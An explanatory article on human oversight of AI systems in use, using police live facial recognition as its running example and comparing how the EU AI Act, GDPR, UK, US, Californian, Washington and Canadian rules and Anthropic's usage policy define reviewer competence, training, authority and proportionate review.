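# Human oversight of AI in use: trained staff, proportionate review and automation bias

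## What human oversight of an AI system means

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system in use and can question, override or stop it. Lawmakers, public buyers and AI suppliers ask for it where a wrong output could hurt somebody, as in medicine, hiring, welfare, policing and war. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires it for the systems it classes as high-risk. The underlying problem is older than today's AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that researchers have spent decades studying people who supervise automatic machinery in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to assign and train people for it, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

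In live facial recognition, for example, police set up cameras in a busy street, often on top of a van. Software turns each passing face into a set of measurements and compares it with the faces on a watchlist of people the police or the courts are looking for. If two faces are similar enough, the software sends an alert. According to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), an officer then compares the two images and decides whether they match and whether to approach the person. The officer may have only seconds to do this because the person is still walking.

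On 23 February 2024, London's Metropolitan Police used such a system near London Bridge. It wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of the case Thompson later brought, officers acted on the match by stopping him, questioning him and asking him to prove his identity. They threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

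### Approval, monitoring and audit

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts oversight arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval before action, often called human-in-the-loop, nothing happens until a person agrees, and the paper compares the person to a gate. Under monitoring with power to intervene, often called human-on-the-loop, the system acts by default and the person works like a switch. An older scale of automation places the two at neighbouring levels. At one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto. An inattentive human blocks the action at the first level but lets it through at the next, even though the increase in machine authority looks small.

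Police facial recognition relies on approval before action. The policy of the British Transport Police (2026), who police the railways, is that a person always decides whether to engage with someone the software has flagged. If the officer is distracted, the flagged person walks on. If the cameras instead controlled a ticket barrier that locked on every match unless a guard released it within five seconds, the guard would compare the same two pictures as the officer, but a moment's distraction would leave someone detained.

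In a later audit, somebody reads the logs days or weeks afterwards and changes the settings, the watchlist rules or the software for future use. This comes too late for the person in the street, but it can reveal patterns across many cases. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, and that eight of them were black. An officer looking at one alert cannot detect such a pattern, so Gaube and colleagues want layers of oversight: people who check individual outputs as they appear, people who study the system's behaviour over many cases, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

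Most real systems mix these arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Similarly, in the police van example, an officer approves each stop, but nobody approves the scanning of each face, and senior officers decide the watchlist before the cameras go on. Whether there is "a human in the loop" therefore depends on which decision is meant.

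Requiring a person's approval does not show whether that person can catch an error. Somebody who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, lets every error through. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective role, held by someone with the preparation and the means to intervene. On their account, an officer who approves stops is part of the process and has to take on the overseer's role as well. This definition is stricter than ordinary policy usage, which counts the approving officer as the human safeguard, but it is useful because a person who runs a process may be too close to it to question it.

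### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that a human overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if four conditions are met. The overseer needs causal power, which means there is an action that would avert the risk, and epistemic access, which means knowing about both the risk and the action. They also need self-control, which means being able to carry out the action, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do so.

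Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The controls needed depend on the use. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking. The officer in the street can decline to approach, or can approach and then let the person go. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give control, such as a stop button that does not work. The officer's right to ignore alerts would be a pseudo-option if a sergeant expected a stop after every alert. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar problem in Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers were authorised to change the result, but some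 local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. This knowledge need not be perfect, but the officer needs much more than two pictures. Glare, dim light, a head covering or a lowered face can spoil a comparison, and the officer should know how often the system errs in such conditions. The officer must also know why the person is on the list. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in Victoria, central London, where officers questioned a man after an alert and soon let him go. The police later explained that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions and that there was no arrest warrant. A few seconds may not be enough to take any of this in. Even a longer look at the two images might not have settled Thompson's case, because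 brothers can look alike.

An officer may have the power and the knowledge and still not be paying attention. Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion, drink or boredom can take away. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's attention would wander. In Victoria the first alert came within an hour and the second about thirty minutes later. Someone watching for alerts at that pace has to stay ready through long stretches when nothing happens. Sterz and colleagues accept that a split-second reaction can also be self-controlled, as when a worker hits the stop button by reflex to save a colleague.

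The officer must also want to reduce the risk, including the risk to the person wrongly flagged. An officer may lack this motivation because of ill will, but also because of ordinary incentives. One whose superiors count arrests has a reason to accept a doubtful alert. So does one who must write a report after dismissing an alert and fears having no good explanation. Tedium may also weaken good intentions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), domain experts had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or under fifteen seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

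Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility also requires the first three conditions, so they sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this view, an organisation cannot fairly blame an officer if it gave them no real choice or no usable information. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Gaube and colleagues call the general danger an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

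The four conditions work well as a checklist for finding out why oversight failed, but less well as a test of whether it succeeds. Each can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because an exam office and a factory floor need different things. They call how much is enough for a particular use an open question. Answering it requires counting errors, which requires some vocabulary.

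### Hits, misses and false alerts

A hit is a correct alert, in which the system flags a person on the watchlist as they walk past. If the system fails to flag them, that is a miss. A false alert flags the wrong person, as happened with Thompson. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), a British border policy, uses two rates to summarise performance. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system flags nine, the recognition rate is 90%. If 1,000 people walk past and it wrongly flags one who is not on the list, the false alert rate is 0.1%.

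Both rates depend on the threshold, the degree of similarity at which the software raises an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but more misses. No setting eliminates both kinds of error, so the police, who choose the threshold for live facial recognition, are choosing which kind to have more of.

The base rate is the share of cases in which the target is present, here the share of passers-by on the watchlist. It largely determines how far an officer should trust an alert, but it is easy to overlook. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use and found that it recognised a person on the watchlist 89% of the time. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the chance of wrongly flagging someone who was not on it was at worst 1 in 6,000. The table applies these two rates to an imaginary crowd of 60,000 people.

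| People in the crowd who are on the watchlist | Expected hits | Expected misses | Expected false alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 178 | 22 | 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 10 | 64% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 15% |

The software is the same in every row. With 200 wanted people in the crowd, the officer can almost rely on an alert alone, but with two, the person on the screen is probably innocent. Results in the street have been much better than this worst case. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's commissioner reported 12 false alerts in a year in which more than three million faces passed the cameras, or about one in 250,000. At that rate, most alerts would be correct even in the bottom row. The count includes only alerts that somebody found to be false, and it doesn't measure misses,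 because a wanted person who walks by unnoticed is not recorded. To estimate misses, testers put staff on a special watchlist and send them through the crowd.

That exercise tests the cameras, and the officer needs a separate test. The same terms apply, since Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring itself as a detection task, but here the officer has to detect the machine's mistakes. Spotting a false alert is a hit, stopping Thompson was a miss, and dismissing a correct match would be the officer's own false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people in the BBC's report. This suggests that the human check filters out some errors, although ten cases are very few and officers may not stop someone for other reasons, such as losing them in the crowd.

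Approval before action also cannot correct missed matches, because the officer checks only the alerts. Even an officer who made no mistakes would not catch the roughly one in nine watchlisted people whom the system fails to flag.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational to attend to other things.

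### What the usual wording leaves open

Policies and contracts often reduce human oversight to a phrase such as "adequately trained staff, proportionate to the use case". This leaves unclear which staff are meant. In a facial recognition deployment, they could be the operator in the van, the officer who approaches the passer-by, or the senior officer who authorised the cameras, and their chances of catching an error are quite different. It is also unclear what the staff should be trained to do. The Metropolitan Police's policy, as the High Court describes it in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), sets training requirements for operators, system engineers and engagement officers. But running the software and telling two similar faces apart are different skills.

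Proportionate review means setting the amount of review for each use according to the work it takes and the harm a mistake could do. Getting a second opinion on every alert takes little work when there are two in an afternoon, but a great deal when there are thousands. Stopping the wrong person in the street to talk does less harm than a mistaken air strike, so it warrants less review.

The phrase also leaves out results. In April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge by Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo to the Metropolitan Police's policy, which the force had adopted some months after Thompson was stopped. The judges had to decide whether the policy's rules limited officers' discretion tightly enough to be lawful. They refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach or effectiveness because these did not help answer that question. An oversight policy can therefore be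 lawful even if nobody has established how many of the machine's errors its reviewers catch.

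## What laws require of the people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Most of the oversight duties concern high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act does not bind the police in London, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. Even in EU countries, the high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU's legislators postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

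### What the system must allow an overseer to do

Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For instance, a facial recognition company might build a screen that shows the two faces side by side and specify that a second officer should check every match. Together, the measures must be proportionate to the risks.

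Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a decision that a person takes;
- interpret the output correctly, such as what a similarity score does and does not show about two faces;
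- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

This list covers two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Understanding the system and interpreting its output belong to epistemic access, while overriding and stopping it belong to causal power. Awareness of automation bias only partly covers a third condition, self-control, because an officer at the end of a long shift can know about the bias and still accept an alert without checking it. None of the five abilities concerns the overseer's intentions, which depend on the employer because a provider could hardly supply them through design.

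Article 14 also requires only that oversight be possible, so a program that ranks job applicants can satisfy the fourth item with a working override that no recruiter ever uses. A guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, is not legally binding but makes two recommendations that are not in Article 14. It recommends that systems include a "forced error mode" to test how much confidence users place in them. This amounts to a seeded test case, a case with a known answer, used to check whether the reviewer catches the mistake. The guide also recommends that organisations evaluate whether staff have absorbed their training.

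One of the guide's examples is an insulin pump that proposes a wrong dose after a fault. A doctor who checks the dose can disregard it. Stopping the pump safely is harder, because the patient may also be harmed if the insulin stops. The words "safe state" therefore matter more for an insulin pump than for software that ranks applicants, which can be switched off with little harm.

Some providers may not know enough about their own product to explain it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on recruitment systems that use another company's general-purpose AI model to read résumés and score applicants. The recruitment system's provider must meet the Act's requirements, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues argue that the deployer then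 lacks this information too and may struggle to oversee the system. A recruiter in that position can reject a ranking but has little basis for deciding when to do so.

### Two people for each biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone. Legislators justify the rule by the significant consequences of an incorrect match for the person concerned, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon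 de Reya.

A second check can help a great deal if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). But a second check also makes more correct matches fail. If each reviewer also wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair will confirm only 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9).

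Two people looking at the same pair of pictures will often be fooled by the same resemblance. A second officer might have found the picture of Shaun Thompson's brother just as convincing. The word "separately" addresses a different problem, in which the second reviewer agrees because the first already has. The same recital allows one reviewer to be the system's operator, and says it can be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. An operator in a police van and an officer in the street could therefore count as two reviewers, but only if the officer compares the faces instead of taking the operator's word.

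The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The police are not exempt automatically, but each member state can use its own law to remove the requirement for a second check in these areas, where a wrong match can lead to arrest or refusal at a border. The exception would not cover a stadium operator that identifies visitors by their faces. One argument for the exception is that a passer-by may be gone before a second officer has checked the match. That argument is much weaker when police search recorded footage.

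### What the organisation must do

Article 26 covers the users of AI systems, whom the Act calls deployers. Its second paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires them to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the closest the Act comes to the usual policy phrase about adequately trained staff, and it is better because it separates competence from training, so a certificate of attendance is not enough if the person still cannot do the job. It also requires authority and support, without which a competent reviewer may be unable to act on what they notice.

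The Act does not define any of these words. "Necessary" presumably means necessary for overseeing that particular system, and the third paragraph lets deployers organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. A hospital and a bank can therefore train people quite differently. Both must still follow the provider's instructions for use, and if those are vague, it is harder to work out what their staff need to know.

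Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation over time and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed. They must keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 of the Act requires the logs to identify the people who verified each result. An auditor could use such logs to see who confirmed a match and how quickly. The logs also make it easier to count how many of the system's errors reviewers catch, but no provision requires deployers to do this.

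Article 26 adds conditions when police use facial recognition on recorded material to find a suspect. They need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to court review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours, except when first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They must document each use in the police file and report annually. They may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. These conditions involve people outside the investigating team, who may be more willing to question a match than an officer who hopes it is right.

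A deployer that breaches Article 26 will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower ceilings for smaller firms. It is much less clear how an authority would prove that a reviewer lacked the "necessary" competence.

### What changed in July 2026

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required providers and deployers of any AI system, not just high-risk systems, to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Originally, they had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy. The article now adds that organisations need not guarantee any specific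 level for any individual.

A recital of the amending law gives the legislators' reasons. Companies had reported that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and data indicated an extra burden, especially for smaller firms. The objection has some force, because Article 4 covers an office that drafts letters with a chatbot as well as a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis. The old wording also only required organisations to try, but it allowed an inspector to ask whether staff knew enough. Under the new wording, the inspector can ask only what the organisation did to help staff learn, so a short online course may be enough even if staff don't remember it.

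The European Commission and the member states must support these efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples. Organisations must still take account of their staff's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people affected. The disclaimer about individual levels refers only to the duty in Article 4, so on its wording it does not weaken Article 26(2), which requires the person assigned to oversee a high-risk system to actually have the necessary competence. From December 2027, a deployer could therefore comply with Article 4 for its whole workforce and still breach Article 26 by assigning someone without that competence to oversee one high-risk system.

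The same law moved the dates for high-risk systems. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The amending articles, set out in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, also contain a long exemption for older systems.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4), for providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
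| Oversight of high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and biometric identification (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk systems in regulated products (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

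"Older" means that the system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules began to apply to its kind. The date of the first unit counts for the whole model. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling that model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. The customers' recruiters would then have no overseer duties under Article 26 either. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, so the exemption may end sooner in practice than the law requires, but it gives companies a reason to put off redesigning a product.

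The amendments may also reduce what Article 14 requires for regulated products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product rules already protect people equally well. In those cases it can limit the Act's requirements, including the provider's duties under Article 14 but not the deployer's under Article 26. This part of the Act no longer covers machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the separate machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028, so that regulation will govern features such as a factory robot's stop button.

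### The draft standard on oversight

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to a harmonised European standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary but is usually the easiest way to show compliance.

In October 2025 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. The measures included a small group to work on the six most delayed drafts and faster publication after a favourable public enquiry. The oversight standard has since reached that enquiry. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité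 lists a companion standard on quality management as published and the human oversight standard as still under development.

The draft covers matters that the Act mentions briefly or not at all. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses on the time available to react, on overload, and on cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It addresses awareness of automation bias separately from testing for it, and includes training material for overseers. For remote biometric identification, it covers technical measures to prevent unreviewed outputs, as well as reviewers' independence and competence.

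If these clauses survive with real content, they could do more for oversight than the general wording of Article 14. An organisation that has to test for automation bias will learn something about its reviewers, which it may not do if it only has to make them aware of the bias. But the standard supports the provider's duties, so a deployer could follow the provider's instructions faithfully and still have to judge for itself whether a particular employee has the competence Article 26 requires. The July 2026 amendments partly address this by adding Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must write guidelines.

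### When a decision counts as automated

Under several other laws, a decision does not count as automated if a person is sufficiently involved, and the organisation then escapes some or all of the special duties for automated decisions. This gives organisations a motive to include somebody who has little effect on the decision.

The best-known rule of this type is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not describe the human who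 intervenes, but in guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities said that the oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how much it matters that a person signs off on a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

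The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender could not explain the score. Because the test depends on how the lender uses the score in practice, a bank employee's full authority to grant the loan does not keep the score outside Article 22 if the employee nearly always follows the score.

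The judgment does not set a minimum override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers must change or reject for their involvement to count. A fixed rate would be a poor test. If reviewers accept 99% of a system's outputs, they may be deferring to it blindly, or the system may be right 99% of the time. Telling the two apart requires cases where somebody knows the correct answer. A target would also encourage reviewers to reject good recommendations to meet it.

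The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act itself sets no requirements for the reviewer's competence, training or authority. It also permits most solely automated decisions, as long as the organisation informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

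California's privacy agency adopted more specific rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who looks only at an applicant's score would not meet this standard, even with full authority to reject the score.

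California's definition is the most usable of the three, since an inspector can ask a recruiter what a score means and what else they read before deciding. But a business benefits from having human involvement that meets the definition, because the technology then falls outside the rules and applicants lose the notice and other rights those rules provide. Like the GDPR and the British law, the definition does not depend on whether the reviewer catches mistakes, so a recruiter could meet it by reading every document carefully and still agree with the program whenever it is wrong.

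### Duties on American public bodies

A 2020 Washington State law regulates state and local agencies' use of facial recognition. When an agency uses the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, those decisions must be subject to meaningful human review. The law defines this as review by people who have had the training it prescribes and have authority to alter the decision. The training must be periodic and cover the technology's capabilities and limitations, how to interpret and act on its output and, where relevant, the human review requirement.

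The agency also has to test the software in operational conditions before using it for such decisions, and to publish an accountability report. Police may not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest. Washington connects training and authority more tightly than the AI Act does, because an untrained reviewer's approval does not count as meaningful review. But the operational test concerns the software, so an agency could learn how often the program errs in local use without learning how often its officers notice the errors.

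The main text for the US federal government is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must train and assess the people who operate such systems well enough for them to interpret the output and manage the risks. Agencies must also provide human oversight and accountability that suit the use and, where feasible, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. They had a year to put the minimum practices in place, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, including those for military targeting.

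M-25-21 mentions assessment as well as training, which implies that somebody checks what the operator can do. But each agency chooses its own assessment and standard, so two agencies with the same software could set very different tests. A memorandum is also easier to undo than a statute. M-25-21 replaced one that the previous administration had issued a year earlier.

### How the texts compare

None of these texts sets a number of training hours or a pass mark for reviewers. Leaving out the hours is reasonable, because a doctor who checks an insulin dose and an officer who compares two faces need different preparation, and a figure that suited both would mostly measure attendance. The lack of a pass mark is harder to defend, since a legislator could require each organisation to choose its own, test its reviewers against it and keep the results. Without such a requirement, an authority may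 discover that a reviewer was not competent only after that reviewer has let a serious error through.

| Text | Competence | Training | Authority | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (applies now) | No guaranteed level for any individual | Measures to support AI literacy | Not covered | None specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | "Necessary" competence, with the ability to understand the system and interpret its output | "Necessary" training | "Necessary" authority, with the ability to override and stop the system | System logs for at least six months, but no required test of reviewers |
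| GDPR, Article 22 | Only in guidelines: competent to change the decision | Not covered | Only in guidelines: authority to change the decision | After SCHUFA, how strongly the decision draws on the output |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No standard beyond "meaningful" involvement | Not covered | Not defined | The extent of profiling is one factor |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Able to interpret the output and manage the risks | Sufficient training for operators | Human oversight and accountability that suit the use | Assessment of operators, to a standard the agency chooses |
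| California's automated decision rules | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Not part of the definition | Can make or change the decision | Must analyse the output and other relevant information, but no required test |
| Washington State's facial recognition law | Follows from the prescribed training | Periodic, on limitations, interpretation and human review | Can alter the decision | Operational test of the software and a public report, but no required test of reviewers |

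## How oversight is scaled to the risk of the use

No law fixes the hours of training or the time for each review, so somebody has to decide how much of each a particular use needs. The amount of oversight varies even within the EU AI Act's high-risk class, because paragraph 3 of *Article 14 Human Oversight* requires the measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

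### Risk, autonomy and context

The relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially any that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For example, if an insulin pump has a built-in dose limit, the doctor has fewer dangerous errors to catch. The relevant risks also include those from foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter treating a rough ranking as final.

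Autonomy is how much the system does without a person's agreement. A ticket barrier that locks on every facial recognition match needs closer supervision than software that only sends an officer an alert. Context is the circumstances in which the system is used. The same face-matching software could be used at an office door, where a rejected employee can show a pass, or in a busy street, where a wrong match may lead to a police stop.

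The Act gives no formula for combining these factors, so it is unclear how far low autonomy can offset high risk. The provider must also choose the measures before selling the system, when it may know little about where customers will use it. A provider that planned for a quiet clinic, for example, may have chosen too little oversight for a crowded emergency department.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) takes a similar approach to automated decisions. It calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter oversight where the risk is lower. It still expects light oversight to be clearly defined, documented and supported by training.

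### Adding a reviewer does not change the class

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a company cannot treat its recruitment program as low-risk under the AI Act just because a recruiter has the last word. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human review does not change. Under the GDPR, by contrast, enough human involvement can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions.

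Taking a use of AI out of the high-risk class just because it has a human reviewer would be circular, since the company would then also escape the duty to make sure that the reviewer is competent.

A provider can still exempt a system for a listed use if its task is minor, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for an assessment, improving finished human work, or detecting departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement. How people work with the system can help show that its task is minor. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, lists some of the Commission's examples from recruitment. A program that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can qualify for the exemption, but one that scores applicants' answers is high-risk. A system that profiles people cannot qualify, however minor its task.

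The European Commission treats a system divided into small parts as a single system when the parts' joint output materially influences the decision. For example, one module might summarise an application, another score it and a third rank the scores.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. These guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission intends to issue separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements, including oversight.

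### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has a more detailed scale. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. As in the EU, the rules still apply when an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system is covered even if it only gives the officer a summary or score.

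Each system has one of four impact levels. The table gives the main requirements in the version of April 2023.

| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Human role | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | None | None |
| II | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | Documentation on the system's design and functions | None |
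| III | High impact, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision and can intervene at specific earlier points | Documentation and completed courses | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | Same as level III | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | Treasury Board |

The human role changes only once, between levels II and III, while the training requirement grows at every level. The extra training makes sense because the people who approve level IV decisions have the same formal power as those at level III but can do more damage if they misunderstand the system. But even at level IV, the department only has to verify that staff have completed their training, not that they can recognise a wrong output.

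The government amended the directive in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the aims included stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still lists a final decision by a human among the requirements for the two highest levels.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal that preceded the amendments, went further than the 2023 version. It called for role-based training at all four levels and for staff to be able to override the system even where it decides alone. Departments would also record overrides and use them to find faults. Such a record can reveal mistakes that officers keep correcting, but not those that nobody noticed.

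Departments find a system's level with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% means level I, up to 50% level II, up to 75% level III, and anything higher level IV. Another 41 questions concern safeguards such as audit trails and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards can deduct 15% from its risk score.

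A system that scores 90 risk points, or 53%, is at level III. Good safeguards would lower its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and move it to level II, where the 2023 requirements do not require a person to make the final decision. Audit trails and privacy protection are useful, but they do not replace an officer who can notice that a particular refusal is wrong.

Adding up points can also hide a serious risk. The impact questions are worth at most 52 points and the question about the type of decision 8, while the data questions are worth 55. A system that scored the maximum on impact and decision type but nothing elsewhere would get 60 out of 169 points, or 36%, and be placed at level II. A real system with such grave effects would almost certainly score points elsewhere too, but a rule that severe and irreversible harm always means level III or higher would still be safer than relying on the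 total.

### Anthropic's rules for its users

AI suppliers also set their own conditions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models requires a qualified person to review certain recommendations before they reach an individual as advice or take effect as a decision. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for the result. The individual must also be told that AI was involved.

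Anthropic's definition, which accepts "training or experience", is looser than the AI Act's requirement for competence, training and authority. An experienced benefits officer could qualify under Anthropic's definition without having learned anything about the mistakes language models make.

The policy requires qualified review in eleven areas: legal matters, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. The requirement applies to recommendations about a particular individual, so a chatbot can explain how a treatment works without a reviewer, but a clinician has to check a dose it recommends for a patient. Within each area, the policy distinguishes little by severity, so changing a worker's shifts requires the same review as dismissing the worker.

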